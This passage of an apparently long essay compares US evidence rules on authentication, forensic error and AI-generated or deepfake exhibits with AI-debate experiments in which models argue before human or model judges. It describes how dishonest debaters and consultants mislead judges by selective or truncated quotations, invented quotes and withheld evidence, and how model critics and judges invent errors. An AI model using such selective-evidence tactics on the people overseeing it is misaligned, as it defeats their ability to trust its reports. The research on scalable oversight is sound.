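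Kim concludes that litigants are more likely to hire biased experts when circumstances already favour them. A trial judge who examines only an expert's methods may never learn of a ledger the expert left out. Kim's model probably understates the problem, because real experts can also choose whichever accepted method suits their client.

Rule 201 lets a court accept some facts without evidence, which is called taking judicial notice. The fact must be generally known in the area, or be one that anyone can look up in a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. For example, a judge could note that February 28, 2023 was a Tuesday. Such facts are close to ideal anchors for an argument, but the parties seldom disagree about them. In a criminal trial, jurors may decline to treat a noticed fact as conclusive.

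The following table sorts the rules by the question they mainly address.

| Question | Rules | What happens before the jury decides |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 602, 901, 902, 1002 | The party offering an item must support its origin and wording, and show that a witness has first-hand knowledge |
| Completeness | 106 | An opponent who knows of a missing part can have it introduced |
| Inference | 201, 401–403, 702, 801–802 | The judge screens out irrelevant, misleading or untested material, and accepts a few indisputable facts |

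Inference has the most rules, but most of them only keep material away from the jury. None of them sets how much weight Hall's email should get. The email could have come from a director who ordered false accounts or from one who thought the timing was debatable and expected the auditors to decide. The jury has to choose, and usually nobody can check how it did so. Rule 606(b) bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations to challenge a verdict, with narrow exceptions, including one for racial bias that the Supreme Court added in 2017.

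### How little authentication requires

Rule 901 requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is genuine. A trial judge who thinks Hall's email is a forgery must still admit it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. The standard for the accountant is higher, because the judge must find that the accountant's methods are more likely than not reliable. An exhibit label therefore means that somebody has offered plausible support for an item's authenticity, and the jurors still have to decide whether it is genuine.

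Doubts about whether a document is authentic also add to doubts about what it means. Suppose jurors think there is a 70% chance that Hall wrote the email and, if Hall did, an 80% chance that Hall meant to deceive the bank. The chance that both are true is 56%, which would fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt if the email were the only evidence of intent.

Fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a person was indicted based on fabricated audiovisual material that a confidential informant gave the government. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. The docket shows no ruling on authenticity, which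 is not very surprising because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to the grand juries that approve indictments. Most federal criminal cases also end in guilty pleas, so nobody offers the evidence at a trial.

### Real samples and wrong conclusions

The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded more than 3,600 exonerations in the United States since 1989. It lists false or misleading forensic evidence as a contributing factor in roughly a quarter of them. In many of these cases, the physical item was what the prosecution said it was.

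In Harris County, Texas, more than a hundred people pleaded guilty to drug offences before a laboratory had tested the substances police took from them. Police had relied on quick chemical kits that change colour when they detect a drug but can also react to legal substances. The laboratory later found no illegal drugs in the samples. The samples were authentic, but the police had drawn the wrong conclusion from a colour change. Because the defendants pleaded guilty, no jury heard a challenge to the kits.

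In a study for the US National Institute of Justice, John Morgan (2023) reviewed 1,391 forensic examinations in 732 cases from the Registry. Errors more often came from reports or testimony that misstated the results or left out their limitations than from mistaken matches by forensic scientists. Neither the Registry nor Morgan's study can give an error rate for forensic work in general, since both cover only overturned convictions. Many of those cases also involved other problems, such as lying witnesses.

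### Does stronger evidence lead to conviction?

If the rules leave inference to the jury, it matters whether juries follow the evidence. In the classic study, *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries heard. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them, with hung juries counted as half a conviction and half an acquittal. In 19% the jury acquitted where the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the jury convicted where the judge would have acquitted. Kalven and Zeisel thought jurors' values and sympathies mattered mostly when the evidence was close.

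Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) partly repeated the study with about 300 more recent trials in four places and found much the same rate of agreement between judges and juries. They also asked judges and jurors how strong the evidence had been. When the evidence was of middling strength, judges convicted more often than juries did, whichever group's rating the researchers used. The complexity of the evidence explained little of the disagreement. The researchers concluded that juries require more proof than judges do before they convict.

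Christy Visher (1987) interviewed jurors from 38 sexual assault trials and found that physical evidence and evidence of force influenced their judgments far more than the characteristics of the victim or the defendant did. Jurors who have just voted to convict may describe the evidence as stronger than it seemed to them at the time, so interviews like these probably exaggerate the influence of the evidence.

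Together, these studies make it hard to argue that verdicts depend mainly on which lawyer performs better. They are weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct, because a judge and a jury who see the same misleading laboratory report may well agree and both be wrong.

### When a machine is the witness

A party can offer an AI system's output as a printed exhibit, but the output is closer to testimony, and nobody can cross-examine a program. If an expert relies on the output, Rule 702 applies. The standard is less clear if a party offers the output directly or through someone who only ran the program.

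A party can authenticate a program's output under Rule 902 with a certificate about the system. The certificate supports a claim about where the output came from, so the opponent can still object that the output is wrong. Suppose a program examines the furniture company's accounts and reports a 93% chance of fraud. The prosecutor could prove that the program printed this figure without showing that 93% of the companies it gives this score have committed fraud.

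The advisory committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The published version, quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. The article objects that trial judges would have to assess the quality of training data, which they have little expertise to do.

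According to Furman's summary of the public comments, some commenters said there was no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or whether unbiased tests of the system could be enough.

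A revised draft from May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. Ordinarily the party would have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances the trial judge could accept other proof. The accompanying note suggests asking several things about a system:

- whether its training data represent the people involved in the case;
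- whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances;
- whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether the opponent and independent evaluators have had access to it.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result, although the party offering it could overcome this with studies showing a low error rate. This standard is stricter than the one most AI debates apply to a debater, because the judge sees what a model said but seldom has an error rate for that kind of claim.

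### Suspected deepfakes

Convincing fabrications can meet the low standard for authentication. Suppose the prosecutor has a voicemail from Hall instead of an email. Ortiz recognises Hall's voice, which is ordinarily enough to authenticate the voicemail under Rule 901. But Ortiz could honestly mistake a cloned voice for Hall's.

The committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) deals with this in two steps. A party that says generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Hall might offer phone records showing no call that day. The prosecutor would then have to show that the voicemail is more likely genuine than not. Ortiz's recognition would not usually be enough, so the prosecutor might need the phone company's own copy. The draft doesn't specify whether a sworn denial from Hall would be enough for the first step.

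Kovařík and Carey's model of AI debate is similar in that the judge can test one disputed feature and relies on the opponent to identify it. The draft rule also requires the challenger to offer some evidence that a recording is fake, so that a party can't force its opponent to prove every recording genuine. As a result, someone who knows a recording is fake but has no evidence may fail at the first step.

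Fear of deepfakes can also help a party who wants jurors to distrust a real recording. The draft note on Rule 901(c) calls this the "liar's dividend" and points out that courts already have ways to limit it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone could fake text messages, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court threw out a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

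Only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that the survey also found that an objection offering nothing beyond the word "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms. The low count could mean that deepfakes are rare in court, but it would not include any that went unnoticed. The judges' answers also brought the Texas case to the committee's attention.

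### Where the proposals stand

Neither proposal is in force in December 2026. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee first voted to publish Rule 707 in May 2025, by 8–1 with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period closed in February 2026. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the revised version, which Furman reports would need another round of public comment before it could go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

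The committee is also holding Rule 901(c) in reserve in case deepfakes become common in court. It planned to hear from technology experts and lawyers on both drafts in October, including whether courts need either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, federal judges must handle a suspected deepfake under the same low authentication standard that applies to Hall's email.

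## Verified quotations from a source text

In AI debate, the closest thing to a documentary exhibit is a verified quotation, a passage that software has matched word for word against the source text and marked as genuine for the judge. A quotation is easier to authenticate than Hall's email, because anyone who has the source can search it for the words, while a court may have little to compare the email with.

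The main experiments with verified quotations use QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. Only the debaters can read the text, and the judge chooses between the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting.

### How the software checks a quotation

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the following procedure:

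1. The debater, a language model, puts tags around any words it presents as a quotation.
2. Software strips the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story.
3. The software searches the story for an exact match.
4. It labels the quotation verified if it finds one and unverified if it doesn't. It ignores any words the debater left untagged.
5. The judge reads the arguments with these labels, under instructions to trust only verified quotations.

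Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The debaters' instructions explained the labels and advised them to point out when an opponent offered no quotations.

A match shows that the quoted words are in the story, which mostly settles authenticity, but it doesn't show that the debater quoted enough of the passage. If the story says "nobody believed he was the murderer", a debater can quote "he was the murderer" and the software will mark it as verified, because those words appear consecutively in the story. If the story had said "he was not the murderer", leaving out "not" would have broken the match. The software therefore detects words missing from the middle of a quotation but not from either end.

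Stripping the punctuation also lets a character's question, "He was the murderer?", match the statement "He was the murderer." A simple search would find "he was the murderer" inside "she was the murderer", unless the software checks where words begin. The procedure can also reject honest quotations. If a debater skips a few irrelevant words and marks the omission with an ellipsis, the match fails and the judge has instructions to distrust the quotation.

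An opponent who has read the story can correct a misleadingly cut quotation by quoting the whole sentence, which the software will also verify. This serves the same purpose as a litigant's right to have the rest of a document read, though it uses some of the opponent's limited space. In a consultancy, nobody except the consultant has the story, so the judge can only ask the consultant for more.

A complete and genuine quotation may still not support the debater's conclusion. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, give an example from a story about people trapped on an alien ship. The machine that runs the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive "in a damaged condition". One writer quoted this to argue for the correct answer, that the ship's main concern was to deliver the passengers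 unharmed. Another quoted the same line to argue that the masters were bounty hunters, since bounty hunters would want their captives undamaged. A third writer replied with a different passage, where the machine says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The first quotation fits both answers, so a judge would need the other passage to choose between them.

### People arguing from short excerpts

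Michael and colleagues used human debaters to stand in for future AI systems that argue well. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of the New York University debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quoted from the story. Together, the two debaters could therefore reveal about 1.8% of an average story in each round. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

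Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone who had read the story would score about 92.5%. The judges came fairly close to that score after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story.

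Quotations alone can't explain the advantage of debate, because consultants quoted more. They supplied 402 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 from the two debaters combined. Consultancies also lasted 4 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates, and revealed 5.8% of the story. Yet consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The quotations were genuine in both conditions, but in a consultancy one person with one goal chose all of them.

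Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted so much because judges had little reason to believe anything else they said. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, so the debater doesn't have to support every claim with a quotation. However, the comparison is weakened because the researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over that time.

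### Debates between language models

The same study also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no benefit from debate. Human judges were right in 78% of the model's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

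Khan and colleagues got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the most convincing one. Debates and consultancies each ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
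| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge in the table is also GPT-4-Turbo, which scored about 92% when it could read the whole story. The human results for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges and 47 questions.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, measured by how often a judge sided with them. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The more persuasive consultants had improved most at defending wrong answers. Debaters were persuasive partly because they quoted accurately. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters more often invented quotations. The improvement in accuracy may therefore depend on having software that exposes invented quotations.

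### Why judges still chose wrong answers

Both research teams read the transcripts that had led judges to a wrong answer and recorded the causes. The figures below are percentages of wrong verdicts, and one verdict could have several causes.

| Cause of error | Michael and colleagues: debate | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
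| Honest side used the evidence badly | 46 | 20 | 67 | 13 |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52 | n/a | 74 |
| Judge overlooked or misread something | 38 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
| Honest side didn't answer its opponent | 21 | 0 | 26 | n/a |
| Quotations could hardly show the correct answer | n/a | n/a | 26 | 5 |

Michael and colleagues had only about two dozen wrong verdicts in each condition, so a single transcript moves their figures by about four points.

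In consultancies, the main problem was incomplete evidence. Khan and colleagues describe consultants arguing for a wrong answer who quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often got none, and they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. A verification label doesn't help, because it applies only to quoted passages.

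In many debates, the story contained a line that clearly proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent, but the honest debater quoted something else or repeated an earlier quotation. Better debaters could fix this, and models have improved greatly since these experiments. But better debaters could also be better at finding genuine lines that support a wrong answer, so it isn't obvious how much accuracy would rise.

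Better quotation may not help when the correct answer is hard to show with quotations. This difficulty contributed to about a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates. For example, a reader may understand from the whole story that a character is lonely, even if no sentence mentions it. A debater who denies this can ask for the line that proves it.

### Quotations without arguments, and arguments without quotations

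Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations helped by removing them. When the experts could only argue, a model judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because experts defending wrong answers could lie more easily. When the experts could only quote, accuracy was well above its level with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments were on balance helping the wrong side.

This result counts against the idea that argument helps a judge find the truth. The judge did better when it saw only the quotations and had to work out for itself what they implied. The researchers still kept the arguments in their main experiments, because people find them easier to read and because real uses of language models involve prose. The result also comes from questions about stories, where a well-chosen line can nearly give the answer. Two lists of quotations would probably help a judge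 less in a dispute over a long calculation.

The human judges seem to have relied on quotations too. In a survey during the project, 81% of the 16 who replied said they mostly used quotations to decide.

The labels work only if the judge pays attention to them, and at first the model judges did not. Khan and colleagues changed the labels on one side's quotations from verified to unverified in finished debates. Under the original instructions, this made almost no difference to the verdicts. Once the researchers explained the labels more fully and told the judge to consider them while reasoning, accuracy was high when the relabelled quotations came from the side defending the wrong answer and low when they came from the other side. Even so, the researchers report that model judges sometimes showed a bias towards believing unverified quotations.

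The relabelling test also shows how much damage a software mistake could do. The correct side's quotations were genuine, but the judge discounted them because of their labels. A debater would face the same problem if an ellipsis kept an accurate quotation from matching the source. Human judges might have noticed that a passage looked plausible, but they couldn't have checked it either.

Khan and colleagues say their results are "limited to setups where the debaters can provide verified evidence to the judge". Without such evidence, they explain, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on some kind of evidence, which would vary by subject. Mathematical debates might need simulators, for example, and debates about physics might need experimental data.

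Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text, with poor results. When GPT-4 acted as both debaters and judge on ten standard tests, it usually did worse than when it answered the questions directly. The one exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 models also failed to help a weaker judge, Claude 2. The models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which made these experiments hard to run. The researchers suspected Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

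### When the judge can open the book

Two earlier experiments gave judges some access to the story, and debate did not help them. The first was *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Paid writers argued for right and wrong answers. Each wrote up to 500 characters of argument and chose one to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story, which was typically about 5,000 words long. Some saw only the story, some saw the story and both sides' excerpts, and some saw the story, excerpts and arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to its place in the story.

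Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments did not clearly help. Those who reported reading the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the workers surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

One explanation was that the two arguments had been written separately, so neither exposed the flaws in the other. Parrish and colleagues therefore hired writers to add counter-arguments with their own excerpts. They picked the better half of 32 candidate judges and gave them up to five minutes per decision. When judges saw only excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant.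 When the researchers gave judges a larger reward for abstaining if unsure, judges were wrong about as often with the arguments as without them.

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their experiment turned out better. Their judges could ask questions. Their debaters had to be ready for another round of criticism, which discouraged claims that an opponent could refute. Their judges also couldn't skim the story, whereas the earlier judges may have learned enough from skimming it to pay little attention to the arguments.

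The last of these reasons limits what the later successes can show. A judge who has the book uses an excerpt mainly to find the right page, and can read on to see whether the next paragraph changes the excerpt's meaning. A judge without the book has to rely on the debaters to find the passage and quote enough of it. Debate helped when judges didn't have the book and started with almost nothing.

### Debaters trained to win

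The debaters in these experiments were people or models following instructions, but the original proposal was to train models through debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes debaters trained this way, all copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates. It then generated pairs of speeches for the same side and learned to prefer the one that left the judge, an adjusted version of GPT-4-Turbo, more confident in that side. The training rewarded debaters for convincing the judge, whether or not their answer was right.

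The judge's accuracy nevertheless rose by 4 percentage points over the second stage of training, and the debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story. Models trained as consultants appeared to quote less as training went on, although the trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. The judge became no more accurate with them.

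Competition thus seems to have rewarded the use of evidence. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so a debater gains by quoting. But more quotations don't necessarily make for better evidence. In one of their transcripts, a debater arguing that a family is travelling through space to make money cites as further support the grandfather's complaint that "these '23 models" were never any good. The complaint has almost no bearing on why the family is travelling.

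To find out what the opponent contributes, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three versions of consultancy:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant argues for one answer | 68% |
| Consultants argue for each answer, and the researchers average two separate judgments | 72% |
| Consultants argue for each answer, and the judge reads both together | 75% |
| Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

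Most of the improvement came from the judge seeing the case for both answers. Letting the two sides reply to each other added at most 2 points, and even this may reflect the debaters' different training. One-turn debates, which left no room for replies, were as informative to the judge as two-turn debates.

So the opponent contributed mainly its own set of quotations. This makes sense if each side picks the best lines for its answer, because the judge then sees evidence that a lone consultant would have left out. But these experiments give little support to the idea that debaters will expose each other's misleadingly cut quotations. The replies may simply have been poor. When Michael and colleagues' judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments, human debaters averaged 2.5 out of 5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6.

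### What newer work changes

All these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far less capable than those available in late 2026. Elasky and colleagues in effect followed the suggestion to try stronger models on problems that the judge can see. The critics in their experiments helped some of the judges, mostly by stopping them from accepting wrong solutions. This suggests that the earlier failures with GPT-4 and Claude 2 were partly due to those models' limits, although programming and logic problems give the judge something other than a text to check.

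Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit. This agrees with Arnesen and colleagues' result on a very different task, and with Khan and colleagues' finding that model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Rebuttals might still matter during training, when a debater could learn to avoid claims that an opponent would attack, but none of these studies tested that directly.

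Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage in the story experiments weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence and not from better checking. That seems right, and finding evidence is still useful. A judge who must decide a question about ten thousand documents can't read them all, and two opposed searchers may find more of the relevant pages than one. But the accuracy figures from hidden stories shouldn't be read as a measure of how well judges assess reasoning. They also come from short texts, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

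### Quotation rules in school debate

American school debaters have long faced the same problem with quotations. In policy debate, two teams debate a proposed government policy and read aloud passages from books, articles and reports. The judge usually hasn't read the sources. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) lists several offences, only some of which exact matching can catch.

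| Offence | Example | Penalty | Would exact matching catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent evidence | The source doesn't contain the quoted words, or the debater won't produce it | Loss and disqualification | Yes, if the software has the source |
| Distortion | Deleting "not" from a sentence | Loss and disqualification | Usually |
| Straw argument | Presenting a view the author describes in order to reject it as the author's own | Loss | No |
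| Clipping | Claiming to have read out a whole passage after skipping parts of it | Loss | Not applicable to written debates |

Quoting "he was the murderer" from a sentence saying that nobody believed it resembles a straw argument, because the debater uses the source's real words to attribute to it a claim it doesn't make. School debate can deal with this because opponents can ask to see the original during the round, and the judge can ask at the end. A photocopy must include the pages before and after the quoted one. Debaters may skip words when reading aloud, but they must keep those words in the written text and may not add ellipses.

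Other leagues have similar requirements. NCFCA (2026), a Christian speech and debate league, requires an excerpt to include enough context for a reader to verify that it fits the author's intent. Its judges can also request any evidence that either team has presented.

Penalties are much harsher in tournament debate than in the AI experiments. A debater who commits distortion loses the round and leaves the tournament, while a model that invents a quotation only has it marked as unverified. Michael and colleagues did not require judges to rule against every debater caught saying something false, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Their judges usually punished obvious lies anyway.

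School debaters also take a risk when they formally allege distortion, non-existent evidence or clipping. The judge should stop the round and examine the evidence, and whichever side is wrong loses. This discourages frivolous accusations, but it may also keep a team from voicing a suspicion it can't prove. Teams can avoid the risk by criticising the evidence informally, and the judge then treats the criticism like any other argument.

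Enforcement depends on somebody noticing the offence. According to the National Debate Coaches Association's *Cheaters Shouldn't Prosper*, clipping is so hard to detect and prosecute that it continues "with alarming frequency". Software checks every tagged quotation whether or not anyone is suspicious, but a school judge can read the surrounding pages, unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments.

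The software could combine the two by displaying some of the text around each verified quotation. Showing 250 characters on either side of a full-length quotation would give the judge three times as much of the story to read, or roughly 10% instead of 3.5% in Michael and colleagues' debates. The judge would see that nobody believed he was the murderer, but would still miss a confession three pages later unless the opponent quoted it.

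## Claims checked by running, measuring or looking them up

A matched quotation, even with the sentences around it, shows only what a text says, not whether the text is true or whether a program works. Bowman wanted debaters to back their claims with evidence such as runnable code. Bowman also wanted the judge to stay at 50–50 when neither side had proved its answer, even if one side had clearly argued better. Many debates would then end without a verdict, but Bowman accepted this so that people could trust the remaining verdicts.

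This rule works only if the judge can tell proof from a good argument, which is hard for a judge who can't check anything. In most experiments with this kind of evidence, the judge had to rely on someone else's check or on its own reasoning, and in one, apparently nobody checked the evidence.

### Pixels that debaters can choose but not fake

In the image experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, the debaters saw a whole handwritten digit and the judge began with a blank grid. On each turn a debater picked a pixel, and the game copied its brightness from the image onto the judge's grid, so the debaters could not fake its value.

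The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from four or six random pixels. Irving and colleagues then left it unchanged and used a search program to choose the debaters' moves. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate their outcomes. The results therefore show roughly what happens when both sides play almost perfectly and can test the judge's reactions in advance. Real debaters would have to guess those reactions.

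| How the judge got its pixels | Correct with four pixels | Correct with six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From a debate in which the liar could switch between false digits | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From a debate in which the liar named its false digit in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The first two rows are directly comparable because the classifier had to pick the true digit out of all ten in both. Debate added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. The last row is not comparable, because the judge had only two digits to choose between, but naming the lie in advance also stopped the liar from changing its claim to suit the pixels already on the grid.

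The order of play also mattered more when the liar could change its story. With four pixels and no advance commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second and only 51.0% when it moved first. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank to about three points. Kovařík and Carey suggest distrusting debates whose outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, which would count against the version without commitment.

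A liar could still mislead the judge by choosing which true pixels to show. The successful lies in the six-pixel game mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy, presumably because each pair shares many strokes. The rules made this worse by letting debaters reveal only pixels with ink. Irving and colleagues point out that an honest debater could otherwise have disproved an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

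The informal cat-or-dog game shows how argument can help choose which single pixel of an image to check. Suppose Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. Revealing the pixel settles its colour, but the judge still has to work out whether that colour in that place means the image shows a cat.

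Outside a game, somebody has to take the measurement. A debater's report that a river contains lead gives the judge only testimony. If the debater instead chooses where to take a sample and an independent laboratory tests the sample, the judge has something closer to a revealed pixel. The debater could still choose an unrepresentative stretch of river, and the test could be unreliable, like the colour-changing drug kits that police used in Harris County.

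### Narrowing a long calculation to one test

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute about a huge calculation by testing one small part of it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate could run as follows:

1. Alice must say how the seven divide between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says there are four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
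2. Bob knows that the second figure is false and challenges it. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob challenges the last figure. Alice says there is one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15.
4. Bob challenges the last figure again, and Alice has to say which number is prime. She says 15.
5. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute about a billion numbers would take about 30 challenges. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

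The same method works for a long computer simulation. Alice states the result halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step that the judge can run. Irving and colleagues note that this fails if the simulation involves chance, because the judge can't reproduce a random step. The method also requires Bob to be able to tell which half is wrong, which he can't do if he only suspects that the total is too high.

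### Judges that trace code by hand

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on problems that a computer can check, but the judge could not run any code. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. One model, the proposer, wrote the solutions, which the critic and the judge assessed. The researchers determined the right verdicts by running the programs on hidden tests and comparing the puzzle grids with the official answers. The judge had to read each program and work out by hand what it would do.

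The judges' score is macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. The table shows how much the score rose when a critic joined, and how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own. The first model in each pair argued and the second judged.

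| Models and task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

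The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points overall. The checking rates are rough because another model, Claude Opus, read the transcripts and no person has yet verified its ratings. But a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large for rating errors to explain.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at assessing solutions, and that advantage shrinks when the judge improves. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic. When they also used the simpler instructions, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

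One programming problem asked for a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree to have. The judge then made up a new case, with three points and a total of 3, and worked out that the resulting tree would have a total of 5. The critic had not proved the program wrong, but its objection showed the judge what kind of case to check.

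In another debate, the critic correctly said that the program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero and would correctly print 1. The program had no such rule and would have printed 4, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence. Running the program once on zero would have exposed the mistake.

Critics also invented errors. They rejected correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates, but correct puzzle solutions in less than 2%. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because a false account of what a program does looks plausible to a reader who isn't running it, while a false puzzle rule has to fit several example grids. In one case the critic overlooked a line that lowers a counter and concluded that a correct program would fail. When the proposer pointed out the line, the critic repeated its original account.

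Telling the judge to check more thoroughly did not reliably solve this. The original instructions required it to trace the code independently and to name a specific failing input before rejecting a program. In some debates where both sides had correctly approved a program, the judge invented a failing input and overruled them. One judge claimed a program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line of code just above prevented it. The researchers suspect that requiring a failing input encouraged the judge to make one up.

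On the puzzles, judges more often checked the wrong thing. When they approved a wrong solution, 89% to 100% of the time they had accepted the proposer's rule and tested it only on examples the proposer had worked through. As in the pixel game, one side could mislead the judge without faking anything, by choosing what the judge looked at.

### Judges that can run programs and search

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI judges that gather evidence themselves before deciding. Most of them assess other models' work without debate, but a debate judge could use the same tools. In a sample of 34 judges with tools, running code and searching were the most common methods. The table lists some of the main tools and how each can still mislead a judge.

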